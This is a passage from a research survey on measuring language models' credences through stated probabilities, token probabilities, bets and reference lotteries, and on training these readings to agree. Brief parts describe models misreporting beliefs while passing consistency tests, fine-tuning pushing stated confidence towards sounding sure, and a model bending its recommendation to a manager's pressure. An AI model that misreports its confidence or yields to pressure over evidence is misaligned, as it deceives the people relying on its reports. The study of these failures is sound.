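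*Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (2024) describes how economists use matching probabilities to study such choices. In one of the standard theories it discusses, people consider a range of probabilities and judge each bet by the worst one. Someone who thinks the probability of the Baikal claim is between 0.60 and 0.80 would treat a bet on the claim as a 60% chance and a bet against it as a 20% chance. The two matching probabilities add to 0.80.

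Measuring both the claim and its negation can therefore reveal ambiguity aversion. With ordinary bets, risk aversion could also explain a total below 1, but with reference lotteries it can't. If the ambiguity aversion is equally strong for the claim and its negation, averaging 0.60 with 1 − 0.20 recovers the middle of the range, 0.70.

Some language models strongly prefer known chances. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered small open models a prize for drawing a red ball and had them choose between two urns. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in unknown proportions. Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, much more often than people do. Olmo3-7B Instruct mostly followed the order of the options, which made it seem to have no preference.

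Tak and colleagues varied the prize but not the known chance, so these results don't show how far ambiguity aversion would lower a matching probability. With no reason to expect more balls of one colour, the two options are equally good, so even a slight preference for known chances could decide every choice. A model that still preferred the known urn when that urn held only 15 red balls would have a much stronger aversion.

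Larger models aren't necessarily safer. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families six questions about preferences, including one from Ellsberg. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six, and the older Claude 2 to only one. Telling models to think like a rational investor who maximizes expected utility made their answers only modestly more rational. All these models are now old.

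The model also has to understand the lottery. Tak and colleagues ran a similar test, in which models chose between a sure 20 dollars and a gamble that paid either 30 or 10 dollars, with the chance of the 30 rising in steps of five percentage points. A model that understands the offer should switch from the sure amount to the gamble only once. In a related test with sure amounts and gambles, models that reasoned before answering switched sharply near the point of equal expected value, while models that didn't reason often made choices that barely depended on the odds.

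### How the method performs with people

Massoni and colleagues compared three elicitation methods on 113 students. The students saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds, said which had more dots, and reported their confidence. One group named a matching probability, another chose from payments based on a quadratic scoring rule, and the third rated their confidence from 0 to 100 with no incentive to be accurate. The researchers used each student's accuracy to calculate the confidence that an ideal observer with equally noisy eyesight would have.

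| Measure | Matching probability | Scoring rule | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of exactly 50% | 3.8% | 25.5% | 7.5% |
| Reports of 100% | 22.6% | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Distance from predicted confidence (lower is better) | 0.325 | 0.418 | 0.416 |
| Correlation between observed and predicted AUROC | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

The distance is the average, over students, of the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of reported and predicted confidence. Matching probabilities were significantly closer to the prediction than either alternative. Risk aversion can explain why so many students in the scoring-rule group chose the option for 50%, which paid the same whether they were right or wrong, but not the many reports of 100%.

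The advantage over direct ratings is less certain than the table suggests. The correlations of 0.36 and 0.29 were not significantly different, and the researchers had told the direct-rating group that they could use the scale however they liked, as long as higher numbers meant more confidence. Students were overconfident with all three methods. When they reported 100%, they were right only 86.9% of the time.

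Other experiments give lottery methods a mixed record. According to *In search of good probability assessors*, matching probabilities distinguished successes from failures better, while the quadratic scoring rule reduced overconfidence. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, compared plain questions with five incentivized methods in a two-player game. Plain questions produced probabilities that were just as accurate and just as consistent with one another. But the incentivized methods predicted people's behaviour better, which matters if the aim is to close a gap between beliefs and actions. An earlier version of the paper reports no differences among the five incentivized methods, so lotteries had no advantage over the others there.

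People may misreport their beliefs even when honesty is provably optimal. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in another paper called *Belief Elicitation*, told people a probability and asked them to report it under a scoring rule that rewarded them with chances of winning a prize. When the researchers explained the incentives clearly, error rates exceeded 40%, and only 15% of participants consistently reported the truth. Healy argues that lists of choices are safer because people need only pick the better option in each row, whereas a scoring rule requires them to combine chances from two outcomes.

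### Lottery experiments with language models

No published experiment seems to have used reference lotteries to measure a language model's credence in factual claims. The decision tests in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* come close, but they compare a bet on the event with a sure amount. Replacing the sure amount with a lottery that has the same prize as the bet and a chance of winning equal to the threshold would remove the effect of risk attitude.

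The closest lottery experiment measured the probabilities that models attach to phrases such as "likely". In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had seven models choose between a stated chance of winning 100 dollars and a win whose chance was described only by a phrase. They used 14 phrases and ten stated chances from 5% to 95%, and defined a phrase's probability as the stated chance at which a model chose each option half the time. If a model chose the stated chance in 96 of 256 trials at 65% and in 160 at 75%, the phrase would have a probability of 70%.

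| Phrase | People | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95 | 82.7 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
| Likely | 80 | 4.8 | 65.0 | 50.1 | 45.7 |
| Somewhat likely | 70 | 8.9 | 46.1 | 44.6 | 4.9 |
| Possible | 60 | 4.5 | 55.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Very unlikely | 10 | 18.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rank the phrases consistently and roughly as people do. This is true of the strongest phrases, but Qwen2.5-7B ranked "likely" below "very unlikely". Readings below 5% seem to mean only that a model usually preferred even the lottery with the smallest chance of winning on the grid to the one described by the phrase. Gemini therefore chose a 5% chance of winning over a "somewhat likely" win about half the time. Gemini probably doesn't interpret "somewhat likely" as 5%. A dislike of vague chances or a preference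 for option K could produce the same result.

The human figures come from *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), in which people read what a speaker believed and gave a number directly. Any difference between people and models in this comparison may therefore come partly from the elicitation method. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* asks models directly for a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 phrases. Using both methods on the same model would show how much the method affects the results.

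Wang and colleagues' first set of phrases gave even less stable results. As the lottery's stated chance rose, some models switched between the two options several times, so no single probability matched the phrase. Qwen2.5-7B chose a 15% lottery over a win described as "extremely certain". The researchers then changed the phrases and the prompt, so their main results come from a set-up chosen partly because it worked better.

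They also replaced numbers with phrases in a standard set of gambles and estimated how heavily each model weighed losses relative to gains. For Mistral 7B, this ratio was 0.57 with numbers and between 0.01 and 2.26 with phrases, depending on which parts of the gambles were replaced. For Qwen2.5-32B, it was 1.21 with numbers and between 0.95 and 2.01 with phrases. These changes don't come from wording alone, because some phrases were poor substitutes for the numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" and "almost certain" replaced 10% and 90%, but their measured probabilities, scaled to add up to 100%, were 32% and 68%.

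### Anchors, labels and order

The prompt states the lottery's chance, q, which may influence the model's credence, c. If the credence moves a fraction w of the way from c to q, where w is less than 1, it becomes (1 − w)c + wq, which is greater than q exactly when c is greater than q. The model therefore makes the same choice, but because the credence is now closer to q, noise is more likely to change it.

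If a researcher runs the whole bisection in one conversation, the first offer stays in the model's context and may keep biasing its choices. For example, a model with a credence of 0.70 that moves a quarter of the way towards the first offer will act throughout as if its credence were 0.65 if that offer is 0.50, or 0.75 if it is 0.90. People show a similar effect. In Massoni and colleagues' experiment, a large share of the direct ratings were 75%, the value already filled in on the scale.

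An option's position or label can affect a model's choice more than what the option offers. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested 20 models and found that conversational models were sensitive to the order of the gambles, while reasoning models were not. If a model always takes the first option, bisection will give a reading above 0.99 when the bet comes first and below 0.01 when the lottery does. Wang and colleagues put the stated chance first and labelled it K. They shuffled the order of the questions but don't describe swapping the labels or positions, so their results can't rule out bias from either.

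A counterbalanced experiment would put each choice in a separate conversation and vary the following:

| What the researcher varies | What a problem would look like |
|---|---|
| Which option comes first | The reading depends on position |
| Which option has which label | The reading depends on the label |
| An earlier offer shown in the prompt | The reading moves towards that offer |
| The claim or its negation | The two readings don't add up to 1 |
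| The size of the prize | The reading changes with the prize |
| A factual claim or a die roll | The reading for the die roll differs from its known chance |

The first two variations, combined with the claim and its negation, give eight versions of every offer. Bisection would take 56 choices per claim. Testing ten lottery chances 20 times each in every version would take 1,600 choices, but would also measure noise.

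The researcher can then estimate the biases by fitting a curve to the choices:

log-odds of taking the bet = k(m − q) + b·o + d·l.

Here m is the matching probability and k measures how strongly the model responds to the lottery's chance. The variable o is +1 if the bet comes first and −1 if it comes second, and l codes the two labels in the same way. The coefficient b measures the order bias and d measures the label bias. With k = 20, b = 2 and no label bias, a model with a matching probability of 0.70 would switch at 0.80 when the bet comes first and at 0.60 when it comes second. Averaging the two switch points recovers 0.70.

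Averaging works only if k is clearly above zero. A model that always takes the first option will choose the bet in half of the counterbalanced trials at every lottery chance, as if it were indifferent. The researcher should therefore report the results for each order separately and discard the reading if the model's choices don't change with q.

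## Whether one underlying credence explains a model's answers

Suppose that after a researcher averages out every order and label bias, a model's matching probability for the Baikal claim is 0.70, but its stated probability is 0.80. Both numbers may come from one credence that at least one method distorts, or they may have no common source. The difference matters for training because the model can learn to express an existing credence only in the first case.

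### What a model's credence would be

Philosophers disagree about what would make it true that a model has a credence of 0.70. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who call a model 75% confident usually mean literally that it has a mental state that helps cause its behaviour, as a person's confidence does. Many of these researchers want to build honest models, and a model that merely imitated a well-calibrated speaker would not be honest in their sense.

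Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive. Models can find their way around an environment described in text and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this ability, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes can predict from a model's activations whether a sentence is true, but they could also do so if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth. And a belief-like state might not come in degrees.

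They also doubt that the usual elicitation methods would track a credence if there were one. A stated probability is a random draw from several numbers the model could have written. Repeated sampling shows the spread, but the spread depends on settings the user chooses. Top-p sampling, for example, draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p, so a p close to zero makes almost any model look perfectly consistent. The problem with token probabilities is deciding which tokens to count. The Baikal reading of 0.93 ignored every token except "True" and "False". It is reasonable to ignore a token like "triangle", but "probably" and "unsure" also express attitudes to the claim. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one credence.

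If credences are mental states, disagreement between elicitation methods is a measurement problem. It doesn't show that the model has no credence, just as two thermometers that disagree don't show that a patient has no temperature. Agreement doesn't prove much by itself either, because the methods could share a fault. Keeling and Street's main complaint was that nobody had found a mechanism linking a model's credences to its answers. Kumaran and colleagues have since found part of such a mechanism in Gemma 3, where changing a signal stored just after the answer changes the confidence the model states.

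Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for credences inside the model from the start. They distrust bets and scoring rules because nobody can really pay a model. They propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief:

- **Accuracy:** on subjects the model should know about, the beliefs that researchers decode are mostly true.
- **Coherence:** the decoded beliefs roughly obey the laws of probability and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence.
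- **Uniformity:** one decoding method works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation to decide what to write, so altering it changes the output appropriately.

A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy alone is not enough, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, often coincide with truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had seemed to detect truth in simple statements. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

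By these standards, two methods that disagree may still measure the same belief, as long as both depend on the same representation. If stated probabilities depend on one representation and bets on another, neither representation fully meets the standard of use. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that researchers might find no representation that meets the standards, and they think it would then not be very helpful to say that the model has beliefs.

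Interpretationists, who follow the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, do not think that having a belief requires any particular inner state. On their view, as *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) summarizes it, a system has beliefs and desires if assuming that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. A good explanation is much simpler than the alternatives and makes accurate predictions across a wide range of circumstances. Disagreement between elicitation methods is then evidence against an underlying credence only when it is unpredictable. If a model states 0.70 and always bets as if the figure were 0.49, a single credence and a fixed dislike of risk explain both numbers. If its bets bear no relation to its statements, attributing a credence to the model does not help explain either.

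One objection to attributing beliefs to models is that believers must be able to change their minds when they meet strong counter-evidence, while a deployed model's weights are fixed. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that models also learn from the text they are given. So even if the objection rules out lasting beliefs, it may still allow beliefs that a model holds during a conversation. A credence would then belong to a model in a particular conversation, and the model could have different credences in two conversations without being inconsistent.

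The most thorough sceptics say that a model only predicts the next token and so believes nothing. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model succeeds. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. A sceptic who regards each answer as an isolated piece of text has no reason to expect answers to one kind of question to predict answers to another, and researchers can test whether they do.

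### One number behind sixteen answers

Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder ran this test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the models read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players have hidden roles, and judged whether one player was secretly a werewolf. In the third, they read about a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

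Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked for a likelihood as a number, a choice of range, or a phrase between "very unlikely" and "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 presented four probability thresholds in three ways. For a threshold of 33.3%, one prompt instructed the model to screen if the probability was at least 33.3%, a second treated a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and a third offered a bet that gained 2 points or lost 1.

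Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For decision j, their equation is

log-odds of choosing "yes" = α_j + β_j × log(z/(1 − z)), with β_j greater than 0.

The constant β_j measures how sharply the decision responds to z. The decision threshold, where the model is equally likely to choose "yes" or "no", is the value of z whose log-odds equal −α_j/β_j. If β_j is 4 and α_j is 2.77, the threshold is z = 0.33, and the model says yes 6% of the time when z is 0.20 and 94% of the time when z is 0.50. The stated probability varies randomly around z, which puts z on the same scale as the numbers the model writes. Under these equations, the answers are independent of each other once z is fixed.

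The researchers fitted the constants on one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Chance would give 0.5. Strong models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

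Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or a more flexible curve than the equation above, barely changed the predictions. This is good evidence that one number was enough for these tasks. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, measured as concordance above the chance level of 0.5. For example, if concordance were 0.90 with all the other answers and 0.87 with the stated probability alone, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%.

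The hidden number might still be something simpler than a credence, such as a rough count of risk factors, which could order the patients well in the kidney task. Smolin and Wilder therefore fitted one equation for all three ways of presenting a threshold, using the threshold each prompt implied, and tested it on a presentation or domain left out of the fit. Predictions for the strongest models remained accurate, explaining about 60% to 80% of the variance. A count of risk factors would not transfer so easily from kidney disease to Werewolf. For weaker models, the predictions became much worse.

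A model with one underlying credence can still give conflicting numbers. This may have happened when weaker models set higher thresholds for bets than for equivalent choices, since Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain the difference. The difference had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined closely.

These results don't establish elicitation-method invariance. Concordance depends only on the order of the credences, so a model whose bets always implied the square of its stated probability could score very well even though the two probabilities differed by as much as 0.25. All 16 prompts also included an instruction to reason before answering, so some of the consistency may come from repeating the same written calculation. The study didn't include token probabilities or reference lotteries, and its thresholds stopped at 33.3%.

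### Decisions that reveal more than the stated number

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, an earlier study by Khurram Yamin, Wilder and colleagues, put the stated probability to a harder test by looking for information in a model's decisions that was missing from that probability.

Suppose a model states a 30% chance of disease for each of 100 patients but diagnoses only 40 of them as ill. If 30% is its real credence for all 100, the disease should be equally common among the 40 and the other 60. If half of the 40 have the disease but only a sixth of the 60 do, the model used something in the patients' records that its stated probability left out. In symbols, the action a should be independent of the true state θ once the stated probability p is fixed:

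Pr(a | p, θ) = Pr(a | p).

Yamin and colleagues call this sufficiency. It doesn't require the researcher to know the model's preferences or attitude to risk. They prove that it holds for a broad class of roughly rational decision-makers, including some that choose partly at random, and for risk-averse agents as described by prospect theory. Risk aversion can make a model diagnose fewer patients at a given credence, but it can't help the model identify which patients are ill.

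Their other test, monotonicity, checks that decisions move in the right direction. As the stated probability of disease rises, the model should shift towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill. It could diagnose the patient as ill, diagnose the patient as healthy, or defer. Deferring may become more common and then less common as the probability rises, so the researchers couldn't test each action separately. They instead looked for a set of relative values d_a for the actions such that the average

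Σ q_a(p) × d_a

never falls as p rises, where q_a(p) is how often the model chooses action a. For example, let d be 0 for "healthy", 0.5 for "defer" and 1 for "ill". If the model chooses these 70%, 20% and 10% of the time at low probabilities, the average is 0.20. If it chooses them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time at higher probabilities, the average rises to 0.65, as it should.

The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases from each of four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, then checked how much the error fell when they added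 the model's decision as a second predictor.

| Model | Average fall in prediction error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |

The gaps were small for the stronger models, and in four of the 16 combinations the action didn't improve the prediction. But the averages combine tasks with very different results. For DeepSeek-R1, adding the action reduced the error by 22% on the heart disease task and increased it by 3% on the crying task.

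Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not restore sufficiency. Recalibration gives every patient with a stated 30% the same new number, say 25%, so it can't separate patients whom the model had treated differently despite stating the same probability for them.

The monotonicity results were better. Nine combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with a weaker condition that allows decisions to stay the same as the probability rises, and only Llama on the fever task clearly failed. The stated probabilities were therefore usually related to decisions in the expected direction, even though they left something out.

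A single credence could still explain these findings. Suppose a model has credences of 0.28 and 0.32 in two groups of patients, rounds both to 0.30 when it states them, and diagnoses illness whenever its credence exceeds 0.30. Its decisions will then contain information that its stated probabilities don't, even though both come from one credence. Smolin and Wilder ran a related test using the number they had inferred from all 16 answers. For highly capable models, the decisions contained little information beyond that number, less than 5% on their relative scale. However, they had used the decisions to infer the number, which may have made the test easier to pass.

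A model that passes both of Yamin and colleagues' tests makes the same choices as some roughly rational agent who believes the stated probabilities. This doesn't prove that the model believes them. The researchers acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

### Three causes of disagreement

When elicitation methods disagree, the model may have no stable credence, it may have one that the methods distort, or it may have different credences in different contexts. Researchers can tell these causes apart by changing how they compare the methods:

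| What the researcher does | No stable credence | One credence, distorted readings | Different credences in different contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages many readings from each method | Methods still rank claims differently | Methods rank claims alike | Methods rank claims alike within one context |
| Fits a correction on some claims and applies it to others | Disagreement remains | Disagreement mostly disappears | Correction works only within one context |
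| Uses every method after the same reasoning text | Disagreement remains | Disagreement remains until corrected | Disagreement shrinks |

The distorted readings in this table are assumed to rise and fall with the credence. All three causes can operate in the same model, so researchers have to estimate how much each contributes.

Ghosh and colleagues provide some of the best evidence against a stable credence. They had five small Qwen2.5 models rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and also choose whether to answer or pass. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2, so answering raised the expected score whenever the credence exceeded two-thirds. The models gave ratings of 90 or more 13,121 times out of 15,000 but passed in 26.8% of those cases. The correlation with the decisions was −0.07 for the ratings and 0.25 for confidence labels. The researchers had set a target of 0.60 in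 advance.

Part of this failure comes from the scale. When nearly every rating is above 90, there is little variation left to correlate with anything. Strong risk aversion could also explain some of the passes. Sampling agreement and an internal probe agreed moderately with each other, but some agreement was to be expected because the probe was trained to predict sampling disagreement. This makes their agreement weaker evidence of a shared signal missing from the ratings. The largest of these models had only 7 billion parameters, so the result is little evidence about current leading models.

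*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) found a more direct sign of instability by asking models the same question three times with the same random-sampling settings. When the options were to oppose a claim, support it or remain uncertain, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer all three times in only 48.6% of cases, compared with 97.9% for Qwen3 8B and 98.6% for Gemma 3 12B. Llama's stated probabilities also varied, with a typical standard deviation of 11.55 percentage points. Whatever causes this variation, a single reading from such a model is a poor guide to the next.

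Repeatable answers can still conflict across formats. Guo and Cui gave the models either relevant evidence or pressure from someone, such as a manager or customer, who wanted a particular conclusion but offered no new facts. They measured how far the models' answers moved on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive numbers mean movement towards the conclusion the evidence or pressure favoured. When Qwen judged whether a claim was right, evidence moved its answers by 0.35 and pressure by 0.12. When it recommended an action, evidence had no clear effect, while pressure moved its answers by 0.18.

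Qwen might have kept one credence throughout and adjusted its recommendation to please the manager. Guo and Cui used simulations to explain why answers alone can't show whether it did. Pressure mainly changed the judgement in one simulated model and mainly changed how the judgement was expressed in another, but the total effect was the same. They could tell the two cases apart only by observing the simulated judgement before the model expressed it, which in a real model would require some way of reading its internal state.

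Irrelevant details of presentation can also distort a measurement of credence. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), rewording a prompt usually made little difference, but changing the order of equivalent evidence mattered. Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite play a chess variant in which one of the opponent's pieces is secretly royal. The model gave the probability that each piece was the royal one. Listing the same pieces in a different order shifted an average of 18% of the probability between pieces. If such an effect always favours the first item, a researcher can remove it by averaging over orders, as with reference lotteries. If it varies unpredictably from claim to claim, it is harder to distinguish from the lack of a stable credence.

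### Credences that depend on the conversation

A model that reasons before answering may reach different conclusions in different conversations. In one, it might recall the volumes of Lake Baikal and the Great Lakes. In another, it might recall only that they are all very large. If the researcher asks for a probability in the first conversation and offers a bet in the second, the two readings may differ even if each accurately reflects the model's credence at the time.

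Smolin and Wilder measured how much the probability a model states depends on the reasoning that precedes it, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They took 30 cases from each domain, had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, and asked for a probability five times after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities stated for a case.

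They then generated 20 pieces of reasoning per case with each model and used all 16 prompts after each one. Answers generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning, sometimes by a wide margin. But even after different reasoning, they predicted each other better than chance. Conversations with the same model therefore seem to start from similar credences and then diverge. If a test of elicitation-method invariance uses a fresh conversation for each method, this divergence will look like disagreement between methods. To avoid that, researchers can give every method the same reasoning text or average over many conversations.

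A model's answers can depend more on context than on how the question is worded. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested both effects on models' preferences and values. Changing the deployment context produced a significant shift in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 10%. These proportions may differ for credences in factual claims. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in what a model says it believes or how it acts after text has built up in its context. That text might come from someone trying to persuade the model, or from its own reading and research.

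Such shifts are sometimes reasonable. A person may give heads a probability of 0.50 both for a coin they know to be fair and for one they know nothing about. Ten heads in a row should change their mind only about the unknown coin. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) looked for a similar difference in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used probes to estimate how strongly a model believed a claim, then paired the claim with other statements the model did not reject. They defined the belief's stability as the share of those pairings in which its estimated strength stayed above a threshold. For example, a model that finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible may hold "Oslo is in Norway" less firmly than "Paris is in France", even if it gives both true claims the same probability.

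The probability of a claim explained less than half of the variation in its stability. In 83.3% of model and subject combinations, among claims with similar probabilities, the less stable ones moved more when someone repeatedly challenged the model. So two claims can have the same credence under every method in one context and very different credences in the next. The probed probabilities were also close to coherent, which gives some support to the idea of an orderly internal representation. However, the researchers trained the probes on labelled examples, and all the models judged the same statements, so some of the order may come from the probes and statements.

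Training should treat these changes differently from distorted readings. If a model has learned something relevant, its credence ought to change, and training it to give the same number in every context would teach it to ignore evidence. It is reasonable to train for agreement between methods only when the model has the same information under each.

### Whether capability will bring agreement

If stronger models are already more consistent, developers might not need to train for agreement. A model that makes good decisions under uncertainty has to weigh outcomes by how likely they are, so training for better decisions could make its bets and probabilities agree as a side effect. This is especially so if the model learns to write down a probability and calculate expected values from it. Smolin and Wilder's results fit this argument. Across their nine models, consistency broadly rose with scores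 on a general capability index, and the effect of presenting a choice as a bet faded. This trend could also explain why Pal and colleagues found so many bets on the wrong side in older models.

Other evidence is less encouraging. The strongest models in Yamin and colleagues' study had the smallest gaps between probabilities and decisions. But more reasoning narrowed GPT-5's gap only slightly, and the intervals with more and less reasoning overlap. On the monotonicity test, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score, and Llama, which did worst on sufficiency, scored slightly above GPT-5 with high reasoning.

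Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were coherent. For example, if a model assigns a 50% chance that a patient smokes, a 40% chance of disease if they smoke, and a 20% chance if they don't, its overall probability of disease should be 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.30. The models usually missed such targets by much more than a simple statistical predictor did, and no model was consistently the best. A model can therefore become more consistent in one respect but not in others.

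Capable models still fail tests that require the numbers to match, such as Dai and Wang's altered confidence scales and Mikaelson and colleagues' high-stakes gambles. Caution may be sensible in the gambles, but it would make credences inferred from bets differ from stated probabilities.

The case for waiting is weakest for token probabilities, because a token probability read straight after a question isn't preceded by any written reasoning. Training that makes a model more useful can even push token and stated probabilities apart. In Terranova and colleagues' comparison, instruction training generally had opposite effects on the calibration of the two. Fine-tuning could also make a model's stated probabilities inconsistent with its decisions. Yamin and colleagues point out that it might teach a model to state systematically distorted probabilities, for example if raters prefer answers that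 sound sure.

As models become more capable, the answers they reason their way to will therefore probably agree more, at least in how they rank claims. There is much less reason to expect the numbers to match across all methods. A comparison of nine models from several developers also can't separate the effect of capability from that of differences in training. A better test would measure one developer's successive models, none of them trained for agreement, using the same prompts, bets, lotteries and token probabilities.

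## Training stated confidence to match another reading

The most direct way to train a model for agreement is to penalize the differences between its readings. For a claim x with readings m_1(x) to m_n(x), the simplest loss adds up the squared differences over all pairs of methods:

L(x) = Σ (m_i(x) − m_j(x))², summed over every pair i < j.

For the four Baikal readings of 0.80, 0.93, 0.49 and 0.70, the loss is 0.4136. Almost half of it comes from the gap between the token probability and the bets.

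A model can reduce this loss to zero without knowing anything, by giving every claim the same credence under every method, whether that is 0.50, 0.90 or any other constant. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for consistency training in general. For example, a model might avoid contradicting itself by becoming too cautious to say anything useful. The paper recommends training for consistency alongside an ordinary objective, or limiting how far the model can drift from its starting point.

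The ordinary objective could be accuracy. If y is 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false, the combined loss is

λ × L(x) + Σ (m_i(x) − y)²,

where λ sets the weight of agreement. Suppose half of the training claims come from a group that is true 90% of the time, and half from a group that is true 30% of the time. A model that always answers 0.50 has an average squared error of 0.25 per reading. Always answering 0.60, the overall frequency, lowers this to 0.24, and answering 0.90 for one group and 0.30 for the other lowers it to 0.15. The agreement term is zero in all three cases, so only the accuracy term gives the model a reason to tell the groups apart.

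The accuracy term requires someone to know which claims are true. A developer without that information can choose one reading as an anchor, hold it fixed, and train the other readings to match it. If the anchor varies from claim to claim, a constant answer no longer gives zero loss.

### Choosing the anchor

Suppose the model gives the four Baikal readings for many similar claims, and 60% of those claims are true. The mean squared distance of the readings from 0.60 is 0.0428. Of this error, 0.0169 comes from the average reading, 0.73, being 0.13 too high. The other 0.0259 comes from the spread of the readings around their average.

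Moving every reading to the average removes only the spread between them. If the readings could move independently, the pairwise loss would take them to exactly the average, 0.73, because it pulls each one towards that value in proportion to its distance from it. In a real model the readings depend on shared weights, so they could end up elsewhere.

| Readings after training | Error if 60% of the claims are true | Error if 90% are true |
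|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.0428 | 0.0548 |
| All 0.73 (the average) | 0.0169 | 0.0289 |
| All 0.70 (the reference lottery) | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
| All 0.93 (the token probability) | 0.1089 | 0.0009 |

The average always does at least as well as the typical reading, since the spread can't be negative. But it may do worse than the best reading, and which reading is best depends on how many of the claims are true. If 60% are true, training the readings to agree on the token probability more than doubles the error.

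Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, show how much the anchor matters in practice. They measured GPT-4.1 mini's sampling agreement on each question, then trained the model to give its most common answer with a stated confidence. The target confidence was the share of samples that gave that answer in one version, and the observed accuracy of answers with that share in the other. For example, if answers on which all the samples agreed were right 70% of the time, the target would be 1 in the first version and 0.70 in the second.

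| Test questions | ECE, raw share as target | ECE, observed accuracy as target |
|---|---|---|
| Expert multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| School mathematics | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Trivia | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The two versions separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The raw shares were overconfident, and the model that learned to state them became overconfident in the same way.

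The reading that stated confidence is trained to match can also change during training. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), a study of ordinary fine-tuning, found that average token log-probabilities rose for most outputs, whether or not the outputs had improved. Scores based on consistency showed the opposite tendency, towards underconfidence. A stated confidence that matches an earlier token probability may therefore not match the trained model's. Token probabilities also depend on the prompt, so the developer has to keep the prompt constant too.

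### Matching token probabilities

In *Direct Confidence Alignment*, Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025) used token probability as the target for stated confidence. They gave three open models multiple-choice questions and recorded each model's stated confidence and the probability of the answer letter it chose. They then made a copy of each response, replacing the stated confidence with the letter's probability. If a model answered B with a stated confidence of 80%, and the letter B had a probability of 0.93, the copy had the same answer with a stated confidence of 93%.

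The researchers trained each model on its own pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. The edited copy was always the preferred response. They never used the correct answers.

They tested the models on four sets of questions, two of which were new to the training. These are the averages before and after training:

| Model | Mean gap between readings (percentage points) | Standard deviation of the gap | Rank correlation between readings |
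|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 → 5.0 | 17.0 → 13.8 | 0.34 → 0.42 |
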